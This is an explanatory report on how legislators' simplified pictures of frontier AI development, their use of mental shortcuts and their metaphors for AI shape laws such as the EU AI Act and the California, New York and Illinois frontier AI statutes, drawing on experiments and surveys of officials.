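# How policy-makers' simplified mental models of frontier AI shape regulatory design

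## What is a mental model of frontier AI, and which laws might depend on one?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Since 2023 the European Union, three US states and, for a little over a year, the US federal government have placed duties on the companies that develop these models. Anyone who writes such a duty has to predict what it will make a company do, and bases that prediction on a simplified picture of how the company works. There are many opinions about how much officials rely on simplified pictures and how those pictures affect the law, but little measurement.

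The set of models that count as frontier also keeps changing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, gave eight examples as of March 2025. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a primer for lawmakers from the think tank Third Way, gave seven in May 2026, none of which were on the earlier list. Some writers also include danger in the definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for models whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety.

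### Mental models, heuristics and bounded rationality

A mental model is a person's simplified picture of how something works, which they use to predict what an action will do. For example, many people think a thermostat works like a tap, so that turning it further makes the heat flow faster. In a simple heating system, the boiler runs at the same rate whatever the setting, and the thermostat only controls the temperature at which the boiler stops. People with the wrong model can still keep their house warm most of the time, but they go wrong when they come home to a cold room and turn the dial to thirty to heat it quickly. The room warms no faster than it would have at a lower setting, and by bedtime it is far too hot.

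A heuristic is a mental shortcut that answers a hard question by using only part of the information. For example, a traveller in an unfamiliar town might choose the fullest restaurant instead of comparing menus, kitchens and prices. This is quick and often works, but it is less reliable next to a coach station, where a restaurant may be full because it is convenient.

Bounded rationality is the wider idea behind both. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, developed it in the 1940s and 1950s to challenge the assumption that people compare all their options and choose the best. He argued that real decision-makers have limited knowledge, time and attention, so they search only until they find an option that is good enough. For example, someone who needs a flat by the first of the month takes the first one she finds that is dry, affordable and near a bus, rather than viewing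 every flat in the city. Simon came to the idea through public administration, so officials were among the first people he applied it to.

Bounded rationality describes the conditions under which people decide, a heuristic is a way of deciding, and a mental model is something a person believes. An official with an excellent mental model of AI development may still use a heuristic the night before a vote. Experts' mental models also leave things out.

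Writers on AI law use "mental model" more loosely. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, by the legal scholar Boine, treats both expert mental models and public metaphors as narratives. In her account, policy-makers, researchers and the public misunderstand one another because some take "AI" to mean a program that screens job applications, and others a machine approaching human intelligence. Her subject is mostly what people think AI *is*. How a company makes a frontier model is a narrower question with its own difficulties.

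### How a frontier model comes about

A company begins by gathering a very large body of text, computer code and often images, which it uses for pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, it repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Developers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP) and call the total the training compute. Sexton explains this to lawmakers by comparing it to an abacus, where compute is roughly the number of times the beads move.

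A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant until developers post-train it. They show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score from a human rater or an automatic check. Post-training gives a model much of its skill at long reasoning and multi-step tasks, and also trains it to refuse certain requests. Developers can turn one pretrained model into several quite different products this way.

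Developers test models throughout this process, checking intermediate versions as well as the final one for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Outsiders do some of the testing too. Sexton notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluates models and works with some developers voluntarily. A test result applies only to the version and conditions tested. For example, a model that fails a task on a single attempt may succeed if it is allowed fifty attempts.

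A company's staff may use a model before the public can. This internal deployment can last weeks or months, and the company may never release the model. Staff use such models for work that includes building more AI. Sexton reports that AI wrote nearly all the code of two recent products, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex.

AI companies can choose how much access to give to a model. They can offer it through a chatbot, charge other firms to connect their software to it, publish the weights for anyone to download and alter, or limit access to a few customers. According to Sexton, in spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest cyber models to selected organisations so that those organisations could repair their software first.

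A released model can become more capable without any change to its weights. Developers and outside programmers connect models to "harnesses", software that lets a model open files, run commands and operate other programs. With more inference compute, the computing power that a user or company uses to run the finished model, the model can also reason for longer or try a problem many times.

The weights also change. Companies retrain models, add safeguards and replace versions, sometimes under the same product name. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers repeat their risk assessments when new techniques or discoveries change what a deployed model can do. The stages above therefore overlap and repeat in practice. For example, a model in internal use helps write the code for its successor and may supply some of the training data.

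The short version is that *a company trains one big model, tests it, then releases it.* This is an illustration, and how many officials believe something like it is a separate question. Like the picture of a thermostat as a tap, it leads to the right prediction in many cases. For example, an official who relies on it will correctly expect a duty to test before release to catch a dangerous product before it reaches the public.

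The predictions go wrong because of what the sentence omits. It leaves out the months of internal use, when a thief could steal the weights or the model could do damage inside the company. It treats training as one event, which leaves out post-training and the possibility that it turns a modest pretrained model into a formidable one. It implies that a test settles what a model can do, but a new harness or more inference compute may change that the following month. It also includes only one company, although other firms build the harnesses and outsiders modify the downloadable models.

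### Five laws that recur

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of the Act covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring. Boine recounts that lawmakers added the provisions on general-purpose AI late, after ChatGPT showed that the original draft had no category for such a system. These provisions require developers to document their models and impose further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

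Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first of the state laws, in September 2025. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it has been in force since January 2026 and requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same plan but sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version on March 27, 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on November 10. The Act will take effect on January 1, 2027.

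Illinois came third with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Its new requirement is a yearly audit by an independent outside body. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that audits begin a year later, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports also begin in 2028.

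Executive Order 14110 is the oldest of the five and the only one no longer in force. President Joe Biden signed it in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

No federal statute has taken its place. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that states are still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The Trump administration has tried to override them through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking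 a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that the new version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the bill. The three state laws remain in place for now, but they could change.

### A belief, an assumption and a deliberate simplification

A rule might require only that a company test a new model before releasing it to the public. This rule works only if little can go wrong before release. That condition is a built-in assumption, a claim about how AI is developed that must be true for a rule to work. A reader can find it in the text, without knowing anything about who wrote it, by asking what would have to be true for the rule to succeed.

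Suppose that two legislators voted for the rule. One has a mistaken mental model, believing that an AI model sits idle until launch day. The other knows that engineers use models for months beforehand, but she could find no majority for inspections inside companies and preferred a rule about releases to no rule at all. She has adopted a knowing simplification, because she is aware of what the rule leaves out and accepts the omission. Since both voted for the same text, nobody can infer from the text alone what either of them believed.

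Inferring a mental model from a law is even harder with real legislation. A parliament can have hundreds of members, who need not share the same mental model. States also copy each other's laws. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that the Illinois law mirrors those of California and New York, and an Illinois legislator can adopt a definition from California without forming any view of what happens in a training run. A law can also suggest more understanding than its legislators have. New York's Act counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original training, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The text therefore covers post-training, which the short version omits, but this doesn't prove that the members who passed it could have said what post-training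 is.

Boine's essay shows how easily an interpretation of a law's text can become a claim about what its makers believed. She argues that the general-purpose provisions of the AI Act embody the belief that more computation brings more capability, which brings more risk. This is a plausible reading of the text, and the Act's compute threshold supports it. But she presents no interviews with officials and no survey, so any claim about their beliefs is an inference from the wording and the order of events. She also says that the AI safety researchers whom lawmakers consulted in a hurry held this belief first. A negotiator could have adopted their threshold because it was the usable one available, without having an opinion about the theory behind it.

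Simplification is easier to document when people do it knowingly, because they sometimes write down their reservations. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a large amount of training compute as an initial way to identify models that might need regulation. In the same passage, they warned that good data and new algorithms can also produce leading performance, and they conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulatory use. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised policy-makers to be ready to replace the metric itself. Sexton calls training compute a workable proxy (something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of something hard to measure) and asks for definitions that consider capability.

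These caveats all come from advisers, though. They show that the weaknesses of a compute threshold were known, and that California's governor had a report describing them three months before he signed SB 53. Whether the people who voted had read the caveats, or would have recognised the problem if asked, can only be settled by evidence about those people, such as interviews, surveys, or exercises in which officials predict what a rule will do.

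The difference matters in practice, even though a rule with a false assumption fails in the same way whoever wrote it. Better information may help a legislator who thinks that models are not used before launch, but it will not help a colleague who already had that information and lacked the votes for a more accurate rule.

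## Do officials reason by shortcuts when a subject is complex, uncertain and urgent?

Elected politicians make many of the same errors of judgement as voters. Researchers have tested this by giving short written problems to officials in Belgium, Canada, Israel, the Netherlands and Chile. None of the problems was about AI. The results are fairly good evidence that politicians use shortcuts, but there is much less evidence on whether complexity, uncertainty or urgency makes them do so more.

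Politicians have staff and experience to help them judge better than the public, and careers that depend on their decisions, but they also receive more information than they can digest. *Heuristics and Political Elites' Judgment and Decision-Making* (Vis, 2019), a review of earlier research, cites a survey in which 74% of Belgian politicians felt overwhelmed by the information they received every day. Vis concluded that political elites use the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and possibly also the representativeness heuristic, judging likelihood by resemblance to a familiar type.

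Using a heuristic isn't always a mistake. Vis describes two schools of research that disagree on this point. The school founded by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studies how heuristics lead people away from the best answer. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that people in a complicated setting can decide better by ignoring some of the information. The experiments on politicians mostly follow Kahneman and Tversky and detect a heuristic by the error it causes, so they miss cases where a politician took a shortcut and got the right answer.

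### Legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the same four kinds of problem to serving legislators in three countries and to samples of citizens. The legislators completed an electronic survey in face-to-face meetings with the researchers, according to the University of Toronto's *This fallacy may explain why U.S. Republicans have made some unpopular decisions*. The citizens answered online, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the setting.

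One problem, a puzzle about a disease outbreak, tested framing, which is the effect of describing the same options in different words. In the classic version, 600 people are at risk, and participants choose between a programme that will certainly save 200 of them and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Other participants see the same options described by the number of deaths, so they read that 400 people will certainly die under the first programme. The odds and outcomes are identical, so a consistent person would choose the same programme under either description.

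The study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* report results for 154 legislators and 1,557 citizens. When the options were worded as gains, 41% of legislators and 36% of citizens took the gamble. When they were worded as losses, the shares rose to 80% and 71%. The wording strongly affected both groups, though legislators chose the gamble somewhat more often than citizens overall.

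Another problem tested status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. Participants chose between an economic plan with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit and one with 5% of each. The researchers told some participants that the 3% plan was current policy and the rest that the 5% plan was. Among legislators, 69% chose the 3% plan when it was current policy, but only 34% chose it when it was the alternative. Among citizens, the share fell from 68% to 40%. The label alone therefore changed the choice of about a third of the legislators.

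Legislators and citizens differed most on a problem about sunk costs. A sunk cost is money that nobody can get back, so it shouldn't affect what to do next. The participants read that the government had invested $500 million in loans to small businesses, and that the programme had returned either $50 million or $200 million less than planned. The department in charge now wanted another $100 million. Of 382 legislators, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens, and legislators were more willing to continue in each of the three countries.

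Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to spend more because of money already lost. But the wording in the supporting materials allows another explanation. The department projected that the new money would recover the whole shortfall and pay back the additional $100 million. A legislator who believed this would expect to spend $100 million and get back $150 million or $300 million, which is a good reason to vote yes even if they ignore past losses.

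The experiment also varied the size of the loss. A larger sunk cost should make people more likely to continue, but 86% of the legislators voted to continue after the small loss and 81% after the large one, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody considered the same request without an earlier loss, so the experiment can't show how many would have agreed anyway. Enthusiasm for public spending doesn't seem to explain the gap, because even the legislators who were more opposed to government intervention voted to continue 81% of the time. Greater trust in a department's forecast might explain it.

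In the last problem, participants chose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum in two years. On average, legislators would wait for at least $14.3 million and citizens for at least $14.6 million, which is nearly the same. These averages exclude people whose answers contradicted one another, who made up about half of the citizens but only three in ten legislators.

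### Dutch councillors and the case of Vera

Vis and Stolwijk's *In ‘A League of Their Own?’* compared 211 elected members of Dutch municipal councils with 260 university students. Several of the problems it set tested for the conjunction error, the mistake of thinking two things together are more likely than one of them alone.

The best known of these problems describes a woman, here named Vera, in terms that suggest a feminist. Participants then rank three statements by likelihood: Vera is a bank employee, Vera is active in the feminist movement, and Vera is both. Suppose that a hundred women fit the description, eight of them work in a bank, and six of those eight are also active feminists. Vera is then more likely to be a bank employee than to be both. Whatever the numbers, "both" can never be more likely than "bank employee", because every woman who is both is also a bank employee. People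 who rank "both" higher do so because "a feminist who works in a bank" sounds more like Vera than "a bank employee" does, so they judge resemblance instead of likelihood.

Of the 186 councillors who ranked the statements, 134 (72%) placed "both" above at least one of its parts. Ranking at random would produce this error about 67% of the time, because four of the six possible rankings contain it. Someone relying on the stereotype would specifically rank "both" above "bank employee". Half of the councillors did that, compared with 85% of the participants in Tversky and Kahneman's original study. The Vera problem is useful for explaining the error, but it is weak evidence that these councillors relied on a stereotype.

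In another problem, some councillors estimated the chance of an earthquake in Groningen, a province known for earthquakes, while others estimated the chance of any natural disaster in the eastern half of the country. Vis and Stolwijk count Groningen as part of that half, so the second event includes the first and can't be less likely. Yet the average estimate was higher for the earthquake. The difference was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test.

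A third version produced no error. Some councillors estimated the chance that their municipality would make the headlines of all the major newspapers in the next year. Others estimated the chance that it would do so because of a terrorist attack on King's Day, a public holiday. The vivid cause was meant to make the event seem more likely, but both councillors and students correctly gave the general event the higher chance. Similar problems easily produce the error in students, so this scenario may have been a poor test.

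The councillors did worst on a task close to their own work. The researchers asked some of them how important it was to deal with 23 people causing a nuisance in their municipality, and how much to spend on it. Others answered the same questions about 53 people. The average importance on a six-point scale was 4.88 for the smaller group and 4.75 for the larger, and the budgets did not differ measurably either. The students, by contrast, gave the larger group more importance and more money. When asked directly later, the councillors agreed that the number of people should affect the budget. They seem to have known the right principle but not applied it when they saw only one number, which suggests that showing officials two cases side by side might help.

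Other results favoured the councillors. When the outcomes of a safe option and a gamble were described as losses, their preference for the gamble rose by 17 percentage points, compared with 33 points among the students. Three tests of the availability heuristic found no sign of it in either group. This casts some doubt on Vis's earlier review, which had found better support for availability than for representativeness, but the tests may have been too weak to detect the heuristic.

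### A patient named Jorge

Relying on one person's story instead of statistics is a shortcut that may matter more for legislation. Cruz (2025) studied it in *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites* by surveying about 300 elected officials in Chile, most of them local. Half read that a patient named Jorge had been treated very badly at a public hospital, and that about 1% of its users complained. The other half read that he had had an excellent experience, and that about 20% complained.

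The story affected officials' ratings of the hospital more than the statistic did. Officials who read the bad story and the good statistic gave the hospital 4.3 out of 10, while those who read the good story and the bad statistic gave it 6.8. The results were similar in a sample of 1,325 citizens, who gave the hospital with the bad story a slightly higher 4.8.

However, few people know what share of patients usually complain about a hospital, and the officials were given nothing to compare the number with. Someone who doesn't know whether 20% is high may sensibly pay more attention to a story they can understand. The experiment also had no group that read only the story or only the statistic, so Cruz could compare the two kinds of information but couldn't measure how much either one changes an official's opinion.

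He also tested memory. At the start of the survey, some officials read about one man's bad experience with the tax service, and others read what percentage of users had complained. After some unrelated questions, they wrote down what they remembered, and coders scored the answers from 0 to 2. Answers about the story averaged 0.79, and answers about the statistic averaged 0.59. In a third experiment, officials chose which of two newspaper articles to read, and a personal headline made no significant difference. About 80% chose the article about drought over the one about wildfires, whichever headline it had.

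If the memory result also held for AI policy, an official who heard a frightening anecdote about a chatbot and saw a table of test results would be more likely to remember the anecdote than the table some weeks later. This is an extrapolation in time as well as subject, since Cruz tested recall only within a single survey.

Prior attitudes also influence how politicians process information, according to Cruz, who cites studies by Baekgaard and colleagues and by Christensen and Moynihan. If so, supplying the missing facts will not be enough to correct a mental model, because officials will interpret those facts through the model they already have.

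Politicians are much like other people in these respects. Vis and Stolwijk summarise a meta-analysis by the political scientist Kertzer of experiments on both elites and the public. The two groups responded alike in most cases. Where their attitudes differed, it was mostly because the elites were older, better educated and more often male. Samples of politicians are small, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. Still, the results make it hard to argue that holding office protects people from ordinary errors.

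### Complexity, uncertainty and time pressure

Officials who regulate a new technology often have to decide quickly about something complicated whose effects nobody can predict. The evidence on whether complexity, uncertainty and urgency increase the use of shortcuts is different for each.

The evidence that complexity leads officials to use shortcuts comes mainly from observing real decisions. Vis found that complexity and uncertainty were the only conditions earlier studies had linked in general to political elites' use of heuristics. The experiments add little, because their problems were about a paragraph long and the researchers did not compare simple versions with complicated ones. The Dutch budget task is slight evidence against this link. Setting budgets is routine for councillors and unfamiliar to students, and Vis and Stolwijk suggest that the councillors may have answered automatically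 while the students had to think. By the same reasoning, officials might think harder about frontier AI because it is unfamiliar, though this would help them less if they don't know how a model is trained.

Several experiments involved uncertainty, but it was well-defined. The disease puzzle states the exact odds, and the earthquake problem requires a single estimate. An official deciding whether a future AI model could help someone build a weapon has no agreed odds and may not know all the ways it could happen. None of these experiments varied how much participants knew, so they can't show that officials rely more on shortcuts as uncertainty grows. Observational studies can't easily show it either, because almost every important political decision is uncertain, which leaves few certain ones for comparison.

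Of the three conditions, time pressure has been tested least in officials. Sheffer and colleagues came closest when they told some participants in the loan problem that an election was a month away and reporters wanted to know how they would vote. Of these legislators, 81% supported the loans, compared with 86% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The added details made the decision more public but didn't give anyone less time to think. The belief that haste makes people use more shortcuts comes from laboratory work on other people. It plausibly applies to officials, who are usually short of time, but these experiments did not measure it.

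The officials also answered alone and immediately, whereas a law normally takes months and passes through staff, committees and lobbyists, some of whom will notice an error. Cruz warns that his experiments may therefore overstate the effect of a story. But discussion only helps if somebody involved sees the problem differently. A committee whose members all heard the same anecdote may become more confident about it.

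### How an analogy brings its own remedy

Analogy is the shortcut most likely to shape a law about something new. People liken the new thing to a familiar one, assume it has the same main problem, and turn to the solution that worked for the familiar one. They often do this before anyone has examined the new thing closely.

Politicians use shortcuts to judge other countries' policies as well as technologies. Vis names the political scientist Kurt Weyland as one of the few researchers who have studied empirically how political elites use heuristics. Weyland argues that many Latin American countries copied Chile's bold pension reform because their policy-makers took its success as typical of what such a reform would achieve, even though their economies differed from Chile's.

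Matthijs Maas lists 55 comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, including a brain, an alien, a slave, electricity and a weapon. He also describes five stages at which a metaphor can have an effect. It can influence what engineers and investors try to build, and which academic fields study the consequences. It can help put a problem on the political agenda, and make some remedies seem more natural than others while officials draft a policy. Finally, legislators can write it into legal definitions, and judges can use it to decide whether an old law covers a new case.

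Most of his evidence is historical, but he cites one experiment, from 2011, that measured the effect directly. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. A majority in both groups still preferred policing and punishment, though it was smaller in the virus group, so even a vivid comparison may change fewer minds than its critics fear.

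The word "cyberspace" shows how the process can work in an institution. For more than a decade, the US military treated the internet as a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. On that view, the diagnosis is that an enemy may attack there, and the remedy is a military command to defend it. Maas writes that this framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises his claim more cautiously, stating that the word helped to justify these steps.

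The caution is sensible, because the military might have wanted a cyber command anyway and chosen a word that suited it. The comparison also leaves out that private companies own most of the networks and software that attackers use and can change them, whereas a navy can't redesign the sea. The best defence against an attack is often for a company to repair its code, which a general has no authority to order. When people think of the internet as a territory, they tend to ask who should guard it and can easily forget the people who built it.

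A less noticeable comparison treats AI as a product. It suggests regulating AI through product-safety law, under which a company tests an item before selling it and compensates anyone it harms. This works well for toasters, because a faulty one is not dangerous until somebody plugs it in. Maas notes that the approach fails to address risks that arise during development. For frontier AI, these include the dangers of internal deployment. A legislator could arrive at the simplified view of AI development (train, test, release) just by thinking of AI as another product.

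In Maas's list, the comparison with nuclear weapons draws attention to different risks, namely races between states and the spread of dangerous technology. The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. They can do this because the material is scarce, hard to produce and physically measurable. Inspectors can compare the amount in a store with the amount in the records, and a shortfall is a reason for alarm.

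A frontier model's weights are a computer file, so a thief could copy them and an inspector would find nothing missing. The model can also become more capable after the inspection if someone connects it to better software. The comparison fits the advanced chips used in training better, because they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. But an agency that counted chips would learn where large models might come from, and little about what an existing model can do or who has a copy.

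Other international bodies suit different problems. Someone who thinks the main difficulty is the cost of research might propose a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. If the difficulty is that governments can't agree on the facts, the natural model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for them. Maas advises policy-makers to ask what other comparisons they could have chosen and which features the current one hides. For the nuclear comparison, that would mean asking what inspectors would count before deciding to use them.

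## What do studies show about how officials picture AI?

Researchers have surveyed officials about AI, sent them emails, counted their tweets and read the records of their hearings. These studies give a fair idea of what officials notice, fear and want, and how well informed they feel. None of them asked officials how a company makes a frontier model. Most of the survey data are also old, because researchers collected them before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or within a few months after it, when governments had not yet adopted any of the five laws.

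### What gets legislators' attention

The study with the most participants is a field experiment, which tests people during their ordinary work instead of in a laboratory. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) asked whether stories interest legislators in AI policy as much as expert information does. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices.

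Each office received one of six messages at random. Some got a story about AI, others got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank. Each kind of message had one version about economic and international competition and one about ethics. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff describe two of the stories, one about growing competition between the US and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

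Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control message, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These percentages are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control message, 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to stories.

"Engagement" here means that someone in the office clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar for legislators. A legislator who clicks on the story of Robert Williams may remain unconvinced, or may agree with it and still vote with her party. The click may also have come from an assistant. In the blog article, Schiff and Schiff call stories at least as persuasive as expert information, but engagement measures attention and can't show that anyone changed their mind.

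Together with the experiments in Chile, this suggests that stories may be no better than facts at getting officials' attention, but influence officials more once they are paying attention. No one has tested both effects on the same officials with a question about AI.

Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more, which suggests some demand for information where it is scarce. But legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also responded more. Some state legislatures meet for only about a month a year, and their members probably need outside information most but have the least time to read it.

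Officials' own tweets are another source of evidence. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied issue frames, which are ways of describing a complicated subject that make one part of it seem most important. He collected about 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public from 2017 to 2019, and 1,477 by members of Congress, and identified those that dealt with innovation and the economy, geopolitical competition, or ethics.

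About 28% of the congressional tweets used the ethics frame, compared with 5% of the public's tweets. The innovation frame appeared in about 28% of congressional tweets and 19% of the public's, and the competition frame in 13% and 4%. Members of Congress were often discussing the ethics of AI years before the current laws.

Schiff also tested whether the public's attention to AI predicted Congress's, or the reverse. When the public tweeted more about AI, Congress tended to do so later. This held for AI in general and for its economic side, but not for its ethics. He warns that the method gives only limited evidence of cause and effect. For example, news of a product launch could reach the public first and Congress a few days later, without either group influencing the other.

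Frames show which part of a subject politicians want to discuss in public, but very little about how they think the technology works. Two senators could post the same sentence about beating China even if one has spent a week with engineers at an AI company and the other thinks programmers write a chatbot's answers by hand.

### How informed officials feel

Many officials say they don't know enough about AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They received 524 complete responses in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later, after it. Just over half of the officials (the paper gives both 52% and 54%) did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their position, and 30% did. Most also thought their local government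 was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

Of the officials who saw each question, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance by 2050, 69% expected more misinformation, and 62% expected more innovation. On jobs in their own community, 48% expected a decrease and 17% an increase.

The officials surveyed in 2023 were much more pessimistic about AI's long-term effects than those surveyed in 2022. In 2022, 37% thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be positive and 35% thought it would be negative. In 2023, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The researchers drew a new sample each year, so the survey doesn't show whether individual officials changed their minds. The officials of 2023 may have learned something real from using ChatGPT or absorbed a year of alarming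 headlines, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

About a quarter of the officials chose "I don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict, and about a fifth did so when asked about inequality, bias or the national economy. Some officials may have no settled picture of AI.

British MPs also rated their own understanding poorly. YouGov surveyed 108 of them in May 2023 for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, although 44% were optimistic about it. Verdict, a technology news site, reported from the same survey that fewer than one in ten MPs thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI. A general election has since replaced many of these MPs.

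Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff before planning AI training for them. According to the IPU, the global organisation of national parliaments, the survey found uneven knowledge and significant gaps in awareness of how to govern AI.

Self-ratings like these are a weak guide to what people know. Someone who thinks a thermostat works like a tap would probably say they understood thermostats. An official who has read a lot about AI, on the other hand, may feel badly informed because she has seen how much experts disagree. The surveys show that many officials lack confidence, but not whether their beliefs are wrong.

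The survey that comes closest to reaching the legislators who wrote the current state laws also has a small, unrepresentative sample. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, or about 2%. Those who replied were probably more interested in AI than those who didn't. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but only 54% of all state legislators. Nobody from California took part, so the survey has no data on the legislature that later passed the first state frontier AI law.

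To measure knowledge, the researchers asked respondents how much they had heard about AI, from "nothing at all" to "a lot". They also gave everyone a definition of AI with examples such as recognising people in photographs, diagnosing skin cancer and blocking spam. Each example describes a system that does one task, so a legislator who answered the remaining questions with a spam filter in mind was picturing something quite different from a general-purpose model that can write code and plan a research project.

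Almost all respondents (96%) thought that AI needed careful management, 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern, and 65% thought it better to start regulating than to wait. The parties differed more over methods. Formal regulation was favored by 67% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight.

Republican and Democratic legislators also differed over whose advice they wanted on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On average, Democrats were more willing to listen to academics, the federal government and international bodies. If legislators act on these preferences, the two parties may learn about AI from different people, and that alone could lead them to picture it differently.

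Newer surveys of federal officials deal with other matters. Hawkins (2026), in *AI use surges among policymakers*, reported on a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. In it, 27% used AI to inform their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which puts AI level with experts and web searches. This figure shows where officials get information, but not whether the information is right. In another survey, described in HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% of congressional aides preferred a mixture of federal and state AI rules to other arrangements. Aides draft much of the legislation, so they would be good people to ask about AI development, but this result concerns only who should regulate it. None of these surveys covered the officials who negotiated the EU's AI Act or those who now enforce it.

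### Officials' words in hearings and reports

In a hearing, officials can describe a technology in their own words while they decide what to do about it, which a questionnaire with fixed answers doesn't allow. Jacobson and colleagues combined their survey with case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. They read testimony, speeches and voting records.

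Idaho's 2019 law covered pretrial risk assessment software, which helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The bill's supporters first wanted to require proof that the software was free of bias. When opponents denied that it was racially biased, the sponsor, Representative Chaney, began to argue against its secrecy instead. He said his main objection was that there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor". The legislature dropped the bias requirement and unanimously passed a law that opened the tools to public inspection.

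Chaney's remark suggests at least a rough mental model, in which an AI system is a scoring formula that somebody is hiding. This is quite accurate for many risk assessment tools. A tool might add two points for an earlier arrest and subtract one for a steady job, and anyone who saw the formula could argue about the points. But the same picture would mislead people about a frontier model, which has billions of weights. Even if a company published them all, a reader wouldn't know why the model gave a particular answer.

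However, the hearing does not show that legislators believed this. Jeff Clayton, who also complained of "black box technology", directed the American Bail Coalition, a trade group of bail insurers. His members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and reformers hoped the software would encourage such releases. Clayton helped draft and amend the bill. The secrecy argument served his members' interests and attracted votes that the bias argument had lost, and it may also have been sincere.

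A case from outside criminal justice also helped. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and Jacobson and colleagues write that this interested legislators who had opposed the bill. This is an example of the kind of influence the Chilean experiments measured, but the lawsuit was also relevant evidence of what can go wrong when a state relies on such software.

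Sometimes legislators leave little discussion of the technology to interpret. In 2019, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. The bill left its House committee without debate or witnesses. The floor debate was largely about whether it was reasonable to require notice, which a legislator can judge without any idea of how the software assesses a face.

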